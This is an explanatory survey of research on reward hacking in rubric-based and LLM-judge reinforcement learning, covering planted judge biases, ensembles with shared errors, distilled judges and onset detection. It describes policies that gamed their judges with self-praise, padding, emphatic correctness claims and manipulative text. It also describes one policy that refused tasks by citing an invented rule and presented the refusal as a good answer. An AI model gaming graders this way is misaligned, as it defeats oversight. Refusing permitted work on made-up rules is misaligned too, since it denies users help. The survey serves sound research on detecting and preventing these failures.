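Suppose someone asks what to do about a twisted ankle. The rubric gives 5 points for advising an X-ray if the person can't put weight on it, 3 for recommending rest and 2 for saying how long recovery takes. An answer that covers only rest and recovery scores 5 out of 10, or 0.5. One that covers the X-ray and rest scores 0.8.

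With a rubric, a developer can see which criteria earned the score, something that is harder with a single overall rating. But the score is still a proxy reward.

### A bias of known size

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL. They start by splitting a judge's score J into three parts:

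J = r + B + ε

where r is the true quality of the answer, B is the combined effect of the judge's biases and ε is random noise. Reward hacking means that the average of B rises during training while the average of r stays flat or falls. In ordinary training nobody can observe r or B separately, and B mixes many biases.

CHERRL therefore adds a bias whose size the researchers choose. One judge scores the answer against the rubric, which gives the clean score. A second judge looks only for one planted feature, such as self-praise, and returns b = 1 if it finds it and b = 0 if not. The policy trains on

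biased score = clean score + α × b

where α sets the size of the bonus. Take the two answers about the ankle, with α at 0.5 and self-praise as the planted bias. The weaker answer ends by announcing that it covers everything the reader needs. The clean judge still gives it 0.5, the second judge returns 1, and the reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.0. The better answer has no such line and keeps its 0.8. GRPO then pushes the policy towards the answer that leaves out the X-ray.

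One of the two quantities the researchers track is the reward gap G(t), the average difference between the biased and clean scores at step t. These scores differ only by a bonus of α for each answer that the second judge flags, so G(t) equals α times the share of flagged answers. With α at 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that the judge flags 20% of answers as containing the bias.

The shortcut prevalence M(t) is the percentage of high-scoring answers, those with a reward of at least 0.99, that contain the planted feature. Fixed text-matching rules detect the feature, so M(t) does not depend on the second judge's verdict. However, M(t) rises easily because an answer with the bonus needs only 0.49 from the clean judge to count as high-scoring, rather than the 0.99 it would need without the bonus.

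Onset is the first step at which both quantities, smoothed over five steps, reach their thresholds:

G(t) ≥ Δ and M(t) ≥ m.

The researchers tried three values of Δ (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four of m (15, 20, 25 and 30%), and took the step that the 12 combinations gave most often as the onset. Because the rule doesn't require the clean score to fall, onset marks when the shortcut has spread, which may not be when the answers got worse.

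The policy was Qwen3-4B, and Qwen3.5-27B served as both judges. The training data came from VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The researchers tested four planted biases on each dataset, one per run: particular words, a warm or polite tone, self-praise and a rigid layout. On HealthBench, for example, the word bias rewarded closing lines that begin with "feel free". In six of the eight runs, the biased score kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell.

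The table lists those six runs. The last column gives two scores on a related benchmark, first for the trained policy and then for a policy trained on the clean judge alone. The benchmark is HealthBench itself, or the instruction-following test IFBench for VerInstruct.

| Training data | Planted bias | Onset (range over thresholds) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score, biased / clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
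| HealthBench | tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 43.2 / 47.4 |
| HealthBench | words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 44.4 / 47.4 |
| VerInstruct | words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 27.3 / 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | layout | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 27.3 / 33.3 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 36.1 / 47.4 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 23.7 / 33.3 |

### Why some biases take longer to spread

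Wang and colleagues use the odds ratio in the table to explain why the onsets vary. They calculate it from the first 60 steps of a run, before any hacking, and count an answer as successful if its clean score is above 0.5. The ratio is the odds that a successful answer contains the bias, divided by the same odds for an unsuccessful one. If it is above 1, the bias is more common in successful answers, so training that rewards those answers also spreads the bias, whereas if it is below 1, the clean score works against the bias.

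The two self-praise runs fit this well, since they have the lowest ratios and the latest onsets. Across all six runs, the rank correlation between ratio and onset is −0.83, which is just short of conventional statistical significance with so few runs.

A further experiment weakens the case that biases with lower ratios take longer to spread. The researchers repeated two of the runs with α at 0.3 and 1.0 and concluded that the pattern held, but their figures don't support this. At α = 0.3, the word bias on HealthBench had a lower ratio than the layout bias on VerInstruct (0.79 against 0.88), yet it had the earlier onset (step 133 against step 316). The order is also wrong at α = 1.0, and it is wrong at all three values of α if the ratio is calculated from the first 30 steps instead of the first 60.

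The ratios also seem too close to 1 to cause such long delays. A ratio of 0.53 would lower a 50% chance of success to about 35%. Even if success were worth a full point and failure nothing, self-praise would lose an answer 0.15 points on average, less than the 0.5 points it gains.

Rarity is a simpler possible explanation. Lyu and colleagues define a flaw's exposure partly by how often the policy produces it. They tested exposure again in six runs with only two planted patterns each, choosing pairs in which the judge accepted the more common pattern less often than the other. In all six, the pattern with the higher exposure was the first to increase sharply. CHERRL's researchers use rarity to explain why two of their eight runs showed no hacking. Polite closings are unusual in instruction-following tasks, and rigid layouts are unusual in medical answers. But the researchers didn't vary how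 often the policy produced each bias, so their runs can't separate the effect of rarity from that of the odds ratio.

After onset, the shortcut's prevalence rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in five of the six runs. The layout bias grew much more slowly, probably because it is harder to produce. When asked directly for each bias, Qwen3-4B produced the required layout in 66% of attempts, compared with 95 to 100% for the other biases. A larger bonus did not make the layout bias grow faster. It took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% prevalence whether α was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

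### What the planted bias cost

Training on the clean judge alone raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the self-praise bonus, the score fell from 42.8 to 36.1. In both datasets, self-praise was the last bias to spread and did the most damage, so a bias that spreads earlier is not necessarily more harmful.

The damage was harder to see on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares pairs of answers. The HealthBench policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 8.5 on it, against 10.6 after clean training. This drop of 2.1 points is smaller than the earlier drop of 11.3, but the two are similar in proportion (20% and 24%). The VerInstruct results are more troubling because the self-praise policy scored higher on Arena-Hard than the cleanly trained one, 10.5 against 8.5, even though its IFBench score was almost ten points lower. Wang and colleagues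 suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favors some of the same habits that the bonus rewarded. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic graders, describes another policy whose answers fooled the held-out judge, a problem that the next section discusses.

CHERRL's clean judge is also a language model, with biases of its own. Two of the researchers graded answers from 24 randomly chosen steps, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. This agreement is close, but it doesn't show whether the judge consistently favours one kind of answer, which is the kind of error a policy can exploit. G(t) can't be used to detect such errors, because the clean score appears in both terms and cancels out. Clean training on VerInstruct lowered the Arena-Hard score from 10.3 to 8.5, which may mean the policy was exploiting the clean judge as well.

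Self-praise, at least, also occurs in ordinary rubric training. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that policies came to claim that their own answers were correct, and that the judge could give such answers high scores. The scores fell when a judge regraded the answers with instructions to ignore these claims and to quote supporting text for each criterion. After 600 steps in one run, all eight answers received full marks in 41% of the groups, so the rubric gave GRPO no training signal in those groups.

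### Finding the onset from the logs

In an ordinary run, a developer has no separate clean score. Wang and colleagues therefore built an agent, a language model with tools for searching and analysing text, and gave it only the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores from each step, which a developer would also have. The agent compares early and late answers, proposes a possible shortcut, counts how often it appears and then narrows down the step where its use began to rise sharply.

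When the agent used Qwen3.5-plus, its estimates differed from the reference onset by 20 steps on average. Its largest error was 82 steps, for the layout bias, but that bias spread so gradually that the estimate still fell within the range of plausible onsets. General-purpose coding agents also noticed all six cases but estimated the onsets less accurately. A simpler monitor, which examined three answers from each of 16 evenly spaced steps, raised no alarm in three of the six runs. The agent's analysis cost about five cents per run.

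It was worse at identifying the cause. In the run with the tone bias, it dated the onset to step 75, close to the reference of 68, but described the shortcut as padding with commentary about the answer. A version that ran on a different Qwen model identified the shortcut as long-windedness. A developer who tried to fix either problem would have left the tone bias in place.

All six test runs contained hacking, so the test could not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a healthy run. The agent also read complete logs after training had ended, whereas a live monitor would have to recognise a shortcut before seeing how far it would spread.

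### A panel that re-marks every new credit

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study judges' naturally occurring errors rather than planted ones. They separate two ways a rubric score can mislead. In a verifier failure, the training judge (which they call the verifier) credits a criterion that the answer does not meet. For example, it might tick the X-ray criterion although the answer only says to keep an eye on the ankle. In a rubric limit, the ticks are correct but the answer is still worse overall, for instance because it mentions the X-ray only after two pages of other advice or adds false claims that no criterion forbids.

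Researchers at the data company Scale AI trained a 7B Qwen2.5 policy on medical or science questions. The reward came from one of two OpenAI models, either GPT-4o-mini (the weak judge) or GPT-OSS-120B (the strong judge). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its scores weren't used in the reward. The panel's models come from three companies, but the panel isn't fully independent of the training judges because OpenAI also made GPT-5.4.

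Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, meaning that it accepted them now but had not at the previous check. They then calculated

exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all new credits).

| Domain and training judge | Agreement with panel before training | Criteria wrongly accepted before training | Exploitation rate during training |
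|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak | 82.9% | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, strong | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, weak | 75.8% | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

An error rate measured before training badly understates how much wrong credit a weak judge will give during training. In medicine, the weak judge wrongly accepted about one criterion in ten on the starting model's answers, but by the end of training nearly two thirds of the new credit was wrong. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, this share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the larger policies exploited the weak judge about as quickly.

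The exploitation rate can also rise because the judge marks inconsistently, which is less worrying. Such a judge will reject some criteria at one check and credit them at the next, and some of these new credits will be wrong even if the policy has not changed. Once real improvement slows, these errors make up a larger share of the new credit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring the share of all criteria that the training judge accepts and a stronger judge rejects.

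Other results confirm that the medical policy was exploiting the weak judge. The panel's score for its answers rose from 0.25 to about 0.38, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score was still rising. On HealthBench, graded by another model, GPT-4.1, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 at step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. When the policy was trained with the strong judge instead, its HealthBench score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

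The 15 to 28% of new credits that the panel rejected under the strong judge are harder to interpret. The researchers compared every judge with human experts on about 3,200 criteria in each domain, using a score that gives equal weight to passes and fails. In medicine, the strong training judge scored 80.2, and the panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9. So when they disagree, the panel isn't obviously right, although requiring all three members to reject a criterion makes a mistake less likely. The human comparison also used different rubrics from the experiment and answers from older models. Judges generally disagree on hard criteria. *Checking the Checkers* cites a test on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, where the balanced accuracy of 18 judges ranged from 56% to 85% and chance was 50%.

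Mahmoud and colleagues also had language models sort about 53,000 cases in which the training judges wrongly gave credit. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied. In the other 29%, it accepted a related but different point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Some of this similarity may come from the models that did the sorting. If it is real, a stronger judge makes fewer errors but of the same kinds, which limits its value as a second reward.

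### A warning that needs no second judge

Monitoring training with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues tried a measure that uses only the policy. They give the policy the rubric, let it write ten answers to each test prompt, and calculate how much less probable those answers are when the same policy doesn't see the rubric. If the difference shrinks during training, this suggests that the policy has learned to do what the rubric asks even when the rubric isn't in the prompt.

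In all four runs, this measure closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak. Under the weak judge, the peak came in the middle of training. The training judge's own score peaked at or near the end, so it gave no reason to stop earlier. The measure can be used to choose a stopping point, but it can't identify which criteria the policy is exploiting.

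As a check on this method, the researchers gave the untrained medical policy the rubric. Its answers scored 0.75 with the panel, about twice what training against the weak judge achieved without the rubric. The model could already meet most of the criteria when told what they were.

### Criteria met, answer worse

Better judging doesn't help with what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three judges compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge with answers from the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

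The judges without a rubric also rated several qualities from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained with the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight was on things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was on things it should avoid, such as errors. During training, the share of the first kind of criteria that the policy met rose from 28% to 43%, while it did slightly worse on the second. Safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to any answer, rose most, from 26% to 60%. The answers nearly tripled in length. They also contained more false claims. This was apparently because they made more claims overall, since the share of claims that were false was almost unrelated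 to how many of these criteria an answer met.

The 78.4% depends partly on the researchers' instructions to the judges, which were to rate conciseness and to place a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it directly penalizes the habits that rubric training encourages. No physicians compared the answers, and the researchers trained each combination of domain and judge only once.

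*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal with a 4B Qwen3 policy. Training raised the rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on physicians' criteria that were not part of the reward fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The paper attributes the reversal more to how the score combines the criteria than to the criteria themselves. In a weighted sum, a policy can make up for missing the one decision that matters by meeting several easy criteria. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained policy wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case.

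The researchers then grouped the training criteria without rewording them, and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. The score on the physicians' criteria ended at 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost none of it. So the missing criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues point to are only part of the problem, at least in medicine.

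The same experiments show that, in some fields, the verdict of a judge without a rubric is weak evidence of whether training worked. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. In science, GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 1%, so an experimenter using only one of these judges would have been confident that training had failed or that it had worked, depending on the judge.

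When models were retrained with the ordinary sum, most of the drop in the medical score came early. The score on the physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps and ended at 23.8 after 300. With a fuller version of the grouped rubric, which also cancelled a group's credit for specified failures such as delaying urgent care, the score was still 50.3 at step 50. It fell to 35.3 by the end of training because the groups were still added together, so the policy could offset losses in one group with gains in another.

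## Adding a stronger judge or several judges: the errors they share

The three frontier models on the medical panel measured exploitation but were not part of the reward. A trainer can also add extra judges to the reward, so that the policy has to satisfy all of them. This helps only if the judges make different mistakes. If they all overrate the same bad answer, their agreement makes its high reward look more trustworthy than a single judge's score would.

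### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers first tried this with ensembles, groups of reward models whose scores the trainer combines into one. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested ensembles of five. The researchers pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The copies at each size differed only in random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of training text. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same data, again changing only the seed. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members all came from one pretrained copy.

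On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones matched human preferences 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But given 16 summaries of the same post, two models with separate pretraining scored the same summary highest only 40% of the time, and two with shared pretraining did so 57% of the time. The models' scores differed more as a policy trained against one of them.

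An ensemble can use this disagreement. The largest reward models, alone or in ensembles, picked the best of 64 summaries, and a still larger reward model compared each pick with the starting model's usual answer. It preferred the pick 85.3% of the time for a single model, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90.0% for an ensemble with separate pretraining.

Reinforcement learning was a harder test. With the smallest reward models, weakening the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the true score, as the larger model measured it, from −0.46 to −1.78 for a single reward model. For an ensemble of separately pretrained models, the score still fell, but by less, from −0.34 to −0.82.

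Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that every member of an ensemble rewarded. In a dialogue task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, and people preferred them no more often than other answers. After training, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was general quality. When the reward was factual consistency, they became shorter and dropped numbers, which left fewer details that could be wrong.

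The researchers suggest that ensemble members disagree in useful ways about answers near the borderline between good and bad in their training data. But a policy can end up far from that data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Judges used for evaluation can share these errors too. The larger reward model, trained on the same preferences as the ensemble, detected less reward hacking than PaLM 2, a Google model that had not been trained on them.

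Newer work has mostly tried to reduce the computation that ensembles need. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) found that scoring with four reward models took four times as long as with one. They instead trained several expert sub-networks inside one reward model, then averaged the experts' weights into a network of ordinary size. Over 3,000 training steps, policies trained on the merged model generally reached higher gold scores than those trained on the four-model ensembles, but their scores still declined after peaking. The gold standard was again a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have missed errors that all the models shared.

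### Averages, minimums and common errors

A trainer with several scores for each answer has to turn them into one reward. The usual choices are the average and the minimum. Suppose three judges each give an honest answer 0.6:

| Answer | Judges' scores | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| Bad, fools two judges | 1.0, 1.0, 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.2 |
| Bad, fools all three | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
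| Good, but one judge misreads it | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.2 |

Averaging three judges' scores can still favour a bad answer that two of them score too high. Taking the minimum score blocks that answer, but also blocks a good answer that one judge scores too low. Neither method stops a bad answer that all three score too high. Some trainers subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average, but this doesn't stop that answer either, because its three scores are similar. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between these methods. The average was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse.

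Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this into a formula. In its simplest version, judge j gives an answer the score

q + c + uⱼ

where q is the true quality, c is an error that all judges make on this answer, and uⱼ is judge j's own error. If the errors are independent of one another and J judges have own errors of equal size, the error of their average has the variance

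Var(c) + Var(u) / J.

Adding judges reduces the effect of their individual errors but leaves their shared error unchanged. Disagreement between judges depends only on their individual errors, so they can agree closely while sharing a large error.

No analysis of the scores alone can reveal an error that all the judges share. If three judges give an answer 0.9, its true quality may be 0.9, or it may be 0.5 with a shared error of 0.4. Telling these cases apart requires outside information, such as a known correct answer.

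A stronger judge is an imperfect outside measure. Afrin and Shihab proved that noise in its scores cannot be distinguished from an error shared by all the judges under test. Two outside measures with unrelated errors would solve this, but they are hard to find. When the researchers compared two held-out judges from different model families, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on GSM8K and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where trainers most need a judge. The negative correlation means that the two judges tended to rank answers to those prompts in opposite orders.

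The formula also shows why optimisation makes a remaining error worse. If a trainer picks the answer with the highest average score out of K candidates, the average overrates that answer by at most about

√(2v log K)

where v is the variance of the average's error. Going from 32 candidates to 1,024 raises this limit by 41%. Extra judges lower v, but only down to the variance of the shared error. The guarantee assumes that the errors have no extreme outliers and covers a limited search, not a policy that keeps changing until it finds the judges' weak points.

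Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K problems. Selecting by the judges' average score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 10.8% for their minimum score and 7.5% for the best single judge. These differences were within the margin of error. Using all five judges gained 2.8 points over the typical single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Only 3% of the answers were correct, so the test is weak evidence about policies that usually succeed.

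### How many independent judges a panel is worth

The same reasoning gives a way to count judges. If the average correlation between the errors of J judges is ρ, the panel reduces noise as much as

J / (1 + (J − 1) ρ)

independent judges would. Three papers from 2026 measured this number. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were worth about two. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels for online shops, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten open-weight models on preference data. The last column below is 1/ρ, which the panel would approach if someone kept adding judges with the same average correlation. For the ten open-weight models, the correlation is the one that the formula implies.

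| Panel | Judges | Correlation | Worth in independent judges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |

Judges from different model families share fewer errors than judges from the same family, but their errors are still correlated. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between two judges' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Giving the same model a new prompt therefore added much less than using a model from another family.

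These panels judged fixed sets of examples, and no model was being trained against them. In that setting, even a panel whose errors are heavily correlated can be useful, and the one in *SynthAVE* was more accurate than any of its members. For training, a better measure is how often all the judges are wrong at once. The nine judges were all wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In just over half of these shared mistakes, the judges saw a contradiction that wasn't there. An error rate of 5% may be acceptable for labelling data, but training rewards a policy for moving towards whatever fools the whole panel.

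### Small judges trained by a strong one

A trainer can use a stronger judge instead of adding more judges. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta studied this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, with a design similar to that of Gao and colleagues. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. They had it score about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, then fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. They used these smaller judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, while gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

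Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while the reasoning judges wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers trained the reasoning judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and scores, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for matching its scores.

Before training any policies, the researchers measured how well each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 738 answers. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

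| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | fell |
| 4B, reasoning, without imitation | 85.1 | fell |
| 8B, reasoning, without imitation | 86.0 | fell |
| 4B, reasoning, with imitation | 85.9 | rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, with imitation | 89.3 | rose to a high level |

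The agreement test did not predict how training with each judge would turn out. Training with the judge that had the highest agreement led to reward hacking, while training with a 4B judge that had lower agreement produced policies that the gold judge rated highly. Two 4B judges whose agreement differed by less than a point had opposite results.

The likely reason is that the test answers, like those in the judges' training data, came from a range of ordinary models. A judge can match the gold scores on such answers by learning the usual signs of quality. But a policy that trains for hundreds of steps starts to write answers unlike any in that collection, so the result depends on how each judge handles unfamiliar text. A judge that has learned to reason like gpt-oss-120b is more likely to agree with it on a strange answer, whether or not the verdict is right. Liu and colleagues did not test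 this explanation directly, but it fits their finding that reasoning judges failed when they had not learned from the gold judge's reasoning.

The amount of reasoning also mattered. The researchers trained 8B judges on shorter versions of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. A judge that wrote about 43 tokens before scoring led to more severe hacking than one that wrote about 200. Neither did as well as the judge that wrote nearly 1,000 tokens.

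Judges without reasoning failed to prevent reward hacking at every size. Most of the policies trained with them eventually earned close to the maximum reward of 9, while their gold scores rose and then fell. With a larger judge, gold scores generally peaked higher and fell later.

Two common safeguards did not stop the policies from hacking the judge. In one experiment, gpt-oss-120b wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the 14B judge used the rubrics both in its own training and when scoring the policy. In another, the researchers added a KL penalty, and hacking occurred at all four strengths they tried, between 0.001 and 0.1. Ackermann and colleagues had found that a KL penalty prevented collapse on school mathematics, but their judge saw the correct answer.

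The gold scores of policies trained with reasoning judges rose slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. But in all of the more than 100 answers that the researchers inspected from the 8B Llama policy, it declined the task, cited an invented rule against the request, and then described its refusal as a good answer. The policy had learned to get high scores for these refusals from the small judge used in training, and gpt-oss-120b scored them highly too.

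The researchers had already instructed the gold judge to mark down manipulative answers, because some had appeared in early trials. They then rewrote the instructions to target this behaviour, but the gold judge still failed to recognise it.

### When a separate judge agrees

The gold judge was not fully independent, since its scores and reasoning had influenced the judges that trained the policy. Liu and colleagues therefore tested the policy on Arena-Hard, which used a different judge and prompts from a different source. That judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 2025, compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time.

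On the creative writing prompts, the 8B policy scored 89.6%, meaning GPT-4.1 preferred its answers to a baseline model's about nine times in ten. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, scored 89.2%, and GPT-4.1's own answers scored 78.6%. On a set of harder technical questions, the 8B policy scored only 39.1%. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical questions. It used somewhat different manipulations, and GPT-4.1 tended to mistake some of its text for part of the user's request.

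The exploit did not appear equally in every run. Policies that started from the two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark, and the researchers suspect the starting model was the reason. The test of transfer was also limited, because OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. Arena-Hard's other standard judge, Google's Gemini 2.5, would have better tested whether the exploit worked across companies. Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because its versions are clearly labelled and its results are easier to reproduce. Judges from late 2026 may resist this exploit, but the policy found it by training against a 4B judge, without access to GPT-4.1.

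The policy scored higher with its training judge, a much stronger judge and a public benchmark. The higher scores were not evidence that the answers were good, because all three judges were wrong about the same answers.

A second judge's approval can add little if the two judges tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose half of a policy's answers are good, and each judge accepts 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. An answer that one judge accepts has a 90% chance of being good. If both judges accept it, the chance rises to 99% when their errors are independent, but only to 94% when their verdicts have a correlation of 0.5 among the good answers and among the bad ones.

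Training can then make the second approval worthless, because the 10% error rate applies to ordinary bad answers, not to ones that training has shaped to fool the judges. If half of the answers are still bad but all the bad ones now fool both judges, an answer that both accept has a 46% chance of being good, slightly below the 50% chance without any judge.

### Four evaluators on school mathematics

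Liu and colleagues used only one judge at a time in the reward. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested whether using several would resist reward hacking for longer. Their policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, was trained on GSM8K problems. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator, their term for a judge, gave to "yes" when asked "Is the answer correct?" In the basic version, the policy evaluated itself, using its current weights.

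At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a policy trained on the correct answers. Wang's policies had gained almost nothing from judges that weren't given the correct answers, so results with a single judge vary between setups. But when Rentschler and Roberts trained for much longer, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The policy's reasoning became formulaic, with emphatic claims that the answer was correct, which seems to have exploited the evaluator's tendency to agree.

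The researchers then added three fixed evaluators from other developers: Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo-Base. The reward, now the average of the four log-probabilities, became noticeably smoother, and accuracy again improved at first. But with longer training, the policy learned to produce similar empty reasoning that most of the evaluators scored highly, and accuracy collapsed as before.

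The collapse is stronger evidence against averaging than it may seem, because averaging logarithms gives extra weight to an evaluator that assigns a low probability. Suppose three evaluators give "yes" a probability of 0.9 and one gives it 0.01. The ordinary average is 0.68, but the average logarithm corresponds to a probability of only 0.29. One very low probability could therefore have cancelled most of the gain from fooling the other three evaluators. The collapse suggests that none of the four often gave "yes" such a low probability. All four were small by current standards, and stronger judges might have taken longer to fool.

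Showing the evaluator some correct answers helped, although adding more evaluators had not. Rentschler and Roberts went back to self-evaluation and gave the evaluator the correct answers to some of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of the problems and declined only slightly when they did it for 1%, or about one problem in each batch of 96. This benefit may not carry over to every judge. The 72B judge that Zhao and colleagues tested was given the correct answer to every problem and still accepted empty responses. One possible reason is that Rentschler and Roberts also gave their evaluator the policy's final answer separately, which made the comparison easier.

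### Right answers that several judges reject

Judges can also share the opposite error and reject good answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained policies with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". A policy earned 1 if the judge accepted its answer, 0 if the judge rejected it, and 0.5 for "I don't know". At their normal setting, lenient judges accepted many wrong answers, so the researchers made them stricter. For the main comparison, they made these judges strict enough to accept only 35% of the untrained policy's answers.

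Before training, the Llama policy could correctly name the capitals of 187 former states in a test set, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. After 120 training steps with a strict 9B judge, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of them. This happened because, in a training set of 750 questions, the judge rejected 11 of the policy's 12 correct answers about capitals of former states. When the researchers prevented the trained policy from saying "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had been refusing.

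A vote among several judges did not fix this. Yue and Vance compared four judges from four different developers. When one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it between 76% and 88% of the time. A majority vote of five equally strict judges rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers, and the two policies stopped naming 85% and 95% of the capitals they knew. Taking the judges' minimum score would reject even more answers, since one judge could reject an answer alone.

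To confirm the cause, the researchers copied one judge's rejections onto the training questions and varied only the 12 verdicts. The Llama policy refused to name 31% of the capitals it knew when none of the 12 answers were rejected, 85% when four were rejected, and 97% when all 12 were.

The policy learned an error that the judges shared. It did not exploit anything, so this isn't reward hacking in the usual sense. The error did not show in the overall figures, because policies trained with random but equally strict rejections refused about as many answers they knew, spread over more topics. The experiment covers short factual answers, and in one attempt with a different task, the judges' rejections did not cluster by topic.

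### When another judge helps

A stronger judge can help more than several similar ones. When Yue and Vance used Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the only judge, the policies kept answering all the capitals they knew. The strong judge in the medical rubric experiment also gave much less wrong credit than the weak one. Neither result shows that a strong judge stays safe however long training lasts. Yue and Vance trained for 120 steps, and the sharp rise in the experiment by Liu and colleagues came only after 700 or more.

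A panel is most useful against errors that only one of its members makes. In those cases, it gives a steadier reward and can let true quality peak higher before it declines. The members should therefore differ in more than their prompts or fine-tuning seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues gained more from combining models that were pretrained separately than from combining models that were only fine-tuned separately, even though all their models shared an architecture and preference data.

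Delaying reward hacking helps if the trainer stops in time, but a panel's scores are no better than a single grader's at showing when to stop.

To find some shared errors before training, Yue and Vance suggest collecting answers that the untrained policy gives consistently, or that someone has checked, and counting how many the judge rejects in each category. The policy will probably stop answering categories where the judge rejects most of these answers. Shared false acceptances are harder to find this way, because the policy may not produce the answers that fool the judges until it has trained for hundreds of steps.

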